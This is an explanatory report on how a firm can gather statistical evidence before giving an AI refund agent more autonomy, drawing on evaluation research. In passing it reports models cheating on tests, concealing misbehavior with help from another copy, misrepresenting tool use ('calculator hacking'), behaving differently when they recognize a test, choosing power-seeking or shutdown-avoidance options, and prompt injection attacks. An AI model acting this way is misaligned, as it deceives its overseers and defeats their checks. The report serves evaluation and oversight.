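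Drawing trial cases at random from the full stream avoids this selection but leaves little evidence about the difficult cases. A trial of 6,000 cases would include about 300 disputed claims. If review catches 80% of failures and finds none in the trial, the failure rate on disputed claims could still be as high as 1.25%. The firm could extend autonomy to simple claims first and keep reviewing the others.

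Simulated customers can supply more difficult cases, if they behave like real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a card-delivery agent at the digital bank Nubank. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of conversations, while simulated ones did so in only 22%. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions, and its failure scores correlated at 0.74 with the real ones. But four versions are too few to make that correlation strong evidence, and the simulated and real scores differed by up to 12 percentage points. The simulation is useful for choosing which version to try next, but much too imprecise for estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,600.

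Even a random sample describes only the period in which the firm drew it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, rates of misbehavior often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives.

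Failures from fraud are even harder to predict from a trial, because their rate depends on what people learn about the agent. Someone who finds a false story that the agent accepts can use it again and tell others. While the payment limit is low and a person checks every refund, few people have reason to look for such a story. The trial could therefore perfectly represent claims made under supervision and still provide little evidence about claims made once the agent has more autonomy.

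### Failures that come in clusters

The bounds so far treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. But refund claims arrive in groups that share a faulty product, a fraud ring or a misreading of policy, and an agent that gets one wrong will probably get others in the group wrong too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If cases come in clusters of size m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, the effective number of cases is n divided by

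1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 6,000 clean refunds came in batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the trial provides about as much evidence as 2,070 independent cases. With an 80% catch rate, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 550. Restoring the original bound would take 17,400 clean cases batched the same way.

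A trial with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The firm has to take a value from past incidents or report a range. At one extreme, ρ is 1 and the trial provides only as much evidence as 300 independent observations, one per batch.

The same problem affects published tests. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The firm ran each one ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models with the automatic check on. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but 4.1% if the ten repeats of each attack always had the same result. Both figures apply only to attacks like these, which Trajectory Labs had optimized against an older Claude model. Real attackers could optimize theirs against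 the newer models.

Clustering also concentrates losses in a short period. Twenty bad refunds in one night may cost no more than twenty spread over a year, but the firm has far less time to notice the first before paying the rest.

### Changes to the model, prompt, tools or harness

The agent's failure rate can change if its model, prompt, tools or *harness* changes. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

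In Nubank's simulations of a later agent, for managing cards, the first version transferred customers to a person unnecessarily in 22.4% of conversations. A manual revision of its prompt and rules for using tools raised that rate to 34.0%. A version with the original prompt and tools but a different architecture had a rate of 28.8%. Replacing the model reduced failures to gather the necessary information from 3.6% to 0.4%, but raised failures on a check of how the agent retrieved information from 2.4% to 35.2%. An overall success rate could have hidden both the gain and the new weakness. The team then revised the prompt to address the weakness. In a live test, the new model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

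Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between evidence being valid and evidence applying to the current system. If a firm replaces the model behind its refund agent, last month's refund record is still accurate, but it describes a different agent. Shajari proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change triggers a recheck of only the evidence it affects.

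If the refund agent gets a new model or prompt, earlier tests showing that the payment system enforces a cap should still apply, as long as the cap is enforced outside the agent. The agent's own failure rate does not automatically carry over. The reviewers' catch rate does not fully carry over either, because a model that writes better may make its mistakes harder to spot. A new tool can also affect old tasks if the agent starts using it for them.

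Some agents revise their own memory or skills as they work, so they can change without anyone releasing an update. If such a change affects the evidence behind an agent's authority, Shajari would not let that authority carry over by default. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed, as when a market crash takes a trading agent outside the conditions it was evaluated in. The scheme depends on someone having listed the right dependencies, and Shajari has tested it only in one simulated trading setting.

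### Removing the reviewer

Giving an agent more autonomy changes the system that was tested. During the trial, reviewers corrected records that the agent may have used in later cases, so its results may have depended partly on those corrections. In Azevedo's simulated software workflow, removing correction at one step lowered quality in three later branches.

When review ends, the firm also loses its main way of finding failures. After that, d is the share of bad refunds that audits, complaints and fraud checks uncover. A customer who wrongly receives $10,000 has little reason to complain, so the record could look better even if the agent gets worse.

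Replacing the reviewer with an automatic check is different from removing oversight, and needs its own evidence. Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The comparison was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks. It provides some evidence for using the automatic check in place of manual approval, but doesn't support running the agent without either.

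### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

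Ordinary tests can be easy to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations, and it labeled at least 98.9% of those from each type of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It seemed to base most of these judgments on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

Both results measure what a model can recognize when asked, not whether it will act on that recognition. There is some evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that Hua and colleagues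 trained to behave differently when it recognized a test. They could remove the difference by altering the model's activations, so that it behaved in a test as it ordinarily would. That experiment shows that a model can behave differently in tests, but not how often this happens without deliberate training.

Other findings are more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their reasoning traces under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates of this, but cautions that models probably sometimes recognize a test without mentioning it.

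A model that recognizes it is being tested might behave better because it infers that someone is watching, or worse because it infers that a simulated action has no consequences. This uncertainty alone can prevent evaluators from reaching a judgment. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

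A trial on real refund claims gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial test does. But the agent can still tell that it is supervised if its instructions mention that a person will approve each payment, or if its tools return "awaiting approval". The firm could hold payments for review without revealing this to the agent, which would remove one difference between the trial and later work.

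### Evaluations built from real usage

Replaying past work can correct several of these faults. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. They compared how often the model misbehaved in these replies with how often it misbehaved after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

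GPT-5.2 labeled the replayed conversations as evaluations about as rarely as it did real ones. On each of three measures of test awareness, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the replays predicted the direction 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

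The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the live system. If the two had matched perfectly, the model's worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

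A fivefold error can decide whether the refund agent passes. To allow for an error that large, the firm would need the replays to show a failure rate below 1 in 8,000, which takes about 24,000 cases with no failures, even if the grader misses none. That is feasible with old claims, because replaying them delays no customers and pays out no money. The firm also knows by now whether many of these claims were fraudulent, so it can grade the agent's decisions on them more accurately than a reviewer could have at the time.

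Tools are harder to replay than text. If the agent asks for a document that nobody requested in the original case, no real reply exists. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate tool results for coding tasks and gave it access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only services. A model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked this access, the figure was 11.6%. Nubank's simulation also replaced any tool that changes records, which left its real systems and their side effects untested. A simulated payment tool would not show whether a slow response leads the refund agent to pay twice.

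Replay also can't show how a fraudster would adapt to the new agent, and it can't reliably find failures that are very rare relative to the sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss.

### How much old evidence still counts

Restarting the count after every update would discard useful information. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 types of misbehavior, and the rates of nine of them changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between the previous model and GPT-5.4. Overall, their replays predicted the rates no better than a forecast that every rate would stay the same. A firm that restarts after every update may also never finish a trial, or may delay improvements to avoid starting over.

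One compromise is to give cases less weight as they age. Azevedo's model does this continuously, so without new observations the estimate returns to what the firm believed beforehand. Suppose evidence about the refund agent loses half its weight every three months. To maintain the equivalent of 6,000 recent cases, the firm would have to review about 1,400 cases a month. That would cost about $7,000 a month, compared with $50,000 for reviewing all 10,000.

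The objection to carrying over an old version's record is that nobody knows how much weight to give it, and a new version may fail in ways the old one never did. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have estimated its rate from earlier models' data, however much they had. If a firm carries over 90% of a 6,000-case record after an update, it needs only 600 new clean cases to get back to 6,000. If reviewers catch 80% of failures, an updated agent that fails once in 500 cases would pass that check 38% of the time, even though it fails at more than three times the break-even rate.

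The objection is strongest after a change of model and weaker after a small change whose effects the firm can trace. In either case, the firm can require a minimum number of new cases, however much weight it gives the old ones. With the same reviewers, 750 new clean cases would rule out a failure rate above 0.5%, even if the old record were worthless.

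## Predicting rare failures and longer runs

After 6,000 clean cases, the firm still knows little about failures that happen once in 100,000 cases, or about how the agent would perform on much longer tasks. Direct evidence could take years to collect, so the firm may try to extrapolate, though each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing cases. The firm can measure how close the agent came to failing, count small errors that sometimes lead to serious ones, or project from short tasks to long ones.

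### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

A trial normally records one attempt per case. But a language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that rejects a false claim once might approve it in one attempt out of 500. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share of attempts in which a query produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger set:

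1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the small set, for example by running it many times.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b.
4. For n future queries, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability. That is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

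Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the upper end approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. The forecast works only if the small set is large enough to have reached that shape and future queries come from the same source.

Suppose the firm runs the refund agent many times on each of 1,000 false claims. It approves the riskiest claim in 1% of attempts and the tenth riskiest in 0.1%. So −ln p falls from 6.9 for the tenth riskiest claim (S = 1/100) to 4.6 for the riskiest (S = 1/1,000), a factor of 1.5. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of claims divides −ln p by 1.5 again. The agent would approve the riskiest of 10,000 claims 4.6% of the time, the riskiest of 100,000 13% of the time and the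 riskiest of a million 26% of the time. A fraud ring that tried a million stories could therefore find one that works in about a quarter of attempts, even though no story in the trial worked in more than 1%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the chance of any failure, and then measured the larger sets to check the forecasts. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions in which it could seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

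| Forecast | Average error of the extreme-value line | Average error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest harmful query | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of any harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest missed by an average of more than three powers of ten. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. With errors this large, the method can't show whether a refund agent fails once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. It is more useful for warning that a kind of claim with no failures so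 far will probably produce one at full volume.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed piece of text, which the developer can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller test used real samples, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten. Sampling can require many runs, such as a million to test 1,000 claims 1,000 times each, but the firm could stop early on claims that are clearly not among the riskiest.

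Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the set. They forecast at most three powers of ten ahead and give no margins of error. They also do not test what happens when queries change after release, though fraudsters would change theirs.

Later papers mostly improve parts of the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme-value theory to 7,725 harmful prompts, using 30% of them to forecast the risk from the other 70%. This is an easier test because the forecast covers only 2.3 times as many prompts as it uses, and paraphrases of one request may appear in both sets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual rare events, which could replace the repeated runs in step 1. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails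 in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model fails under a stated distribution of prompts, without access to its internals. Searching for the worst prompts can find severe failures but can't measure how often they occur.

No such refinement helps if the worst cases are of a kind that the sample doesn't contain. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability of this. If a share ε of cases belongs to a rare kind, the chance that m trial cases include none of them but N later cases include at least one is

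(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If one claim in 10,000 uses a new fraud scheme, there is a 57% chance that a sample of 1,000 claims misses it and the next 10,000 include it. The line through the ten riskiest claims would then describe only familiar kinds of fraud. If the sample did include one or two claims from the scheme, the forecast would depend heavily on how many it contained. To fit the line to the scheme, the firm would need many more than ten such claims, and so a sample well above 100,000.

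### Precursors and near misses

A *precursor* is a minor error or near miss that sometimes leads to a serious failure. If precursors occur at rate q and a share r of them lead to serious failures, then serious failures that start this way occur at rate q × r. Because precursors are common, a short trial can measure q well. Using q to predict serious failures assumes that r is known and stays the same.

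Suppose the refund agent skips the order check in 60 of 6,000 trial cases, and none of the 60 leads to a bad refund. The estimate of q, the rate of skipped checks, is 1%. But 60 cases without a bad refund only show that r, the chance that a skipped check leads to one, is below 4.9%, so the failure rate by this route could still be 0.049%. The full 6,000 cases already gave a bound of 0.05% without any analysis of near misses, assuming the reviewers missed no bad refunds. Near misses are therefore informative only if the firm can learn r from other evidence.

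The firm could estimate r from old claims. If it samples 3,000 of them and finds that skipping the check would have caused a bad refund in six, r is about 0.2% and the failure rate from skipped checks is about 1 in 50,000. With both q and r at their upper bounds, the rate is about 1 in 20,000, which would take 60,000 cases without a failure to show directly.

That estimate is too low if the agent skips the check more often on fraudulent claims. This might happen if it tends to skip the check when a customer sounds certain, as fraudsters often do. The value of r can also rise after the trial, once people learn that the agent sometimes skips the check. And the estimate leaves out bad refunds that happen in other ways, such as those based on forged documents that pass the check. A low precursor rate therefore cannot put an upper bound on the agent's total failure rate.

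A precursor can also stop predicting failures once someone acts on it. If the team corrects the agent whenever a reviewer notices a skipped check, reviewers will find fewer skipped checks. The agent may be checking more orders, or it may be recording checks it never made.

METR (2026) raises a related worry in its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior, in some incidents by trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. But it did this fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

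METR credits OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. The refund firm could apply the same idea by keeping one measure that nobody uses to train or adjust the agent, such as a comparison of the agent's reports with the order system's log.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

A firm may also want to know whether an agent that does well on ten-minute tasks can work for a day. The usual measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the agent about six times on each, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. A four-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how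 long the agent can work unattended.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. He assumes a constant hazard: for every minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of making an error that ruins it. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps, all of which had to succeed. Doubling the length of the task then squares the probability of success, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The horizon at any other success rate s is

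T(s) = T(50%) × ln s / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon 1/700. When Ord wrote, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about 1/4 instead of 1/3, a difference he considered within the margin of error. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were between 1/6 and 1/4 of 50% horizons.

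Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant half-life much less well. On METR's original suite, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and Claude would have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%.

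### Why the model misses

Part of the mismatch may be noise. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes can raise the 50% horizon considerably. METR (2026) puts the lower end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes. Applying Ord's ratio to that figure gives an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27.

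The 80% figure is uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's newer suite of 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a small difference in success rate in that range corresponds to a large difference in task length.

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, however precisely success is measured. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If Opus 4.5 had a constant hazard within each task, with a half-life of 16 minutes on a quarter of tasks and about eight hours on the others, its average success would be 80% at 27 minutes and close to 50%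 at 4 hours 49 minutes, in line with METR's measurements. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that some mixture of constant hazards can always reproduce a curve of METR's type if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about an eleventh of the 50% horizon. METR's figures are therefore evidence against one hazard rate for all tasks, but not against a constant hazard within each task.

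Another explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, because an agent that has got through the early steps has understood the problem. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ to Ord's model. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is lower. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard. But he was puzzled that the fitted κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other agents. Its two horizons alone would require a κ of about 0.48, while a κ of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

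Zhao argues that the fall may only be apparent. The agent fails early on the harder tasks, so the average hazard declines even if it is constant or rising within each task. Repeated runs can help distinguish these possibilities. If each task has a constant hazard, requiring two runs to succeed instead of one should halve the 50% horizon. A falling hazard would shorten it by more than half, and a rising one by less.

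Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. On the original suite, the results for five leading models, including Opus 4.5, point to a rising hazard. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that difficulty varies equally among tasks of every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or only that difficulty increases faster with task length for AI than for people.

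These disagreements matter most at the success rates a firm would need. The table shows the 99% horizon for Opus 4.5, calculated from the same two measurements.

| Assumption | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, based on the 50% horizon | 4 minutes |
| Constant hazard, based on the 80% horizon | 73 seconds |
| METR's type of curve, through both horizons | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve, through both horizons | 2.5 seconds |

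The estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the refund agent needs a success rate far above 99%. Hamilton estimates that telling two such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort them.

METR would count an overnight queue of 300 refunds as one short task done 300 times, since each claim can be handled separately. At the break-even failure rate, the chance of at least one bad refund in the queue is 17%. That calculation fails if an early mistake affects later claims through the agent's memory. The firm can test for this by placing the same old claims at the beginning of some queues and the end of others, then comparing the failure rates. Zhao recommends a similar experiment for long tasks, with repeated runs of the same task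 at several lengths.

### Few tasks at the top of the range

Extrapolating to longer work is also difficult because METR has few long tasks. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If an agent completed all five, the upper bound on its failure rate for such tasks would still be 45%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

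Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) moved to the newer suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Changing the domain can make a far greater difference, since METR's January note gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually. A refund agent that has to click through screens could therefore do much worse than its model's software horizon suggests.

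### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended more on how METR treated cheating than on the number of tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

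| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

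A firm deciding how much autonomy to give an agent should count cheating as failure. If the refund agent closes a claim by marking the fraud check complete without running it, it hasn't done the work the firm wanted, even if the refund turns out to be correct. The firm should also record such cases separately from honest mistakes, since a longer task gives the agent more chances to find a forbidden shortcut.

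### Newer measures and real work

METR has since tried a measure that doesn't need increasingly long tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve the same improvement more cheaply than an agent. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure can record partial progress, but so far it covers only this project.

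In a November 2026 report, METR measured the pace of improvement rather than a new time horizon. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is right, a fixed set of test tasks will become too easy for new models sooner.

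Data from real work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside two AI companies to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. But Naam estimates that the gap for current models is 33 to 41 times. He attributes much of it to real work being messier than tasks a computer can score, and a disputed refund claim is messy in the same way.

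## Capability that a limited trial does not show

An agent may be able to do more than it did in its trial. *Capability* is what an agent can do under favourable conditions, while a trial shows only what it did with the attempts, computing budget, harness and prompts it had. Suppose the refund agent never changed its own payment limit during its trial. It may be unable to, or it may have had no reason to try, given up after one error message, or lost track of a procedure with several steps. In the last three cases, different working conditions could lead the agent to change its limit, even with the same underlying model.

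*Elicitation* means trying to bring out a model's capability through more attempts, more compute, a better harness, better prompts or further training. A model might also underperform on purpose, but a trial can miss much of its capability even if the model never does this.

### Too few attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

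1 − (1 − p)^k.

An ability that works 1% of the time has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten tries, since 0.99^10 is 0.904. An evaluator needs 69 tries for an even chance of seeing it and 299 for a 95% chance.

An evaluator could estimate this probability by making k tries and noting whether any succeeded, but a single yes or no is a very noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, made a larger number of tries n, counted the successes c and calculated

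pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries that all failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of k-try samples without a success. If an agent succeeds once in 20 tries, half of all possible samples of ten include that success, so pass@10 is 50%.

Putting the observed rate of 5% into the first formula gives only 40%. This method gives estimates that are too low on average, because underestimating p raises the calculated chance of total failure, (1 − p)^k, by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. The pass@k formula does not have this bias.

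Pass@k can still mislead when every try fails. Its estimate is then zero for every k, but 20 failed tries are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. At that rate, ten more tries would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success.

The tries must also be independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluators who apply the formula to the test cases within a single submission. Similarly, 20 refund claims that the agent handles once each do not count as 20 tries at one claim, because the chance of success varies too much between tasks. Codex had a 90% chance per sample on one published programming problem and 0.5% on another. Across 164 problems, it solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had the same 28.8% chance, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass@k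 for each task before averaging.

Repeated tries are most useful to someone who can recognize a success. With 100 samples per problem from an improved version of Codex, testing every sample found a correct program for 77.5% of problems. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability found one for only 44.5%. A fraudster who tries many stories on the refund agent can always tell whether one worked by checking whether the money arrived.

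### At least once and every time

A customer needs the agent to work every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k tries succeed is p^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this chance to measure the reliability of customer-service agents. Evaluators can estimate it from n tries with c successes as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible samples of k tries that contain only successes. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, reports this figure alongside pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds.

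| Success rate per try (p) | At least one success in 8 tries | Success in all 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | almost zero |
| 10% | 57% | almost zero |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

The best agents that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try. When given eight tries at each retail task, they succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

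The chance of at least one success in several tries is the better measure of danger when one success is enough to cause harm and the agent or someone else can try again. If the refund agent could change its payment limit in 10% of tries, a test that required eight successes in a row would almost never detect that ability. Reliability is better measured by the chance of succeeding every time, because a test that counted only the best of eight tries would make the agent look perfect even if it handled claims correctly in only 90% of them.

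### Too small a computing budget

Evaluators usually limit how long an agent can work on a task, often by capping its *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, measured the effect of giving six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets on five benchmarks. It used five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarized earlier work when the record grew too long.

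| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
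| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising a lower starting budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on them by about 25%.

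HealthBench is usually run with a very small token budget, but adding more tokens hardly helped. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. HealthBench results did improve by 14 points between the first submission and the best one, but some of that gain would be lost in practice because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

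Larger token budgets greatly improve models' success on cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved some tasks, about 8% of AISI's set, only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The larger runs cost about $10 each on average, which a determined attacker could easily afford. In a separate experiment with simulated corporate and industrial networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

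A low token cap mostly hides ability on long tasks. On the software and cyber tasks that AISI analyzed, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. This pattern holds even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so inefficient agents don't fully explain it. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a cap that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

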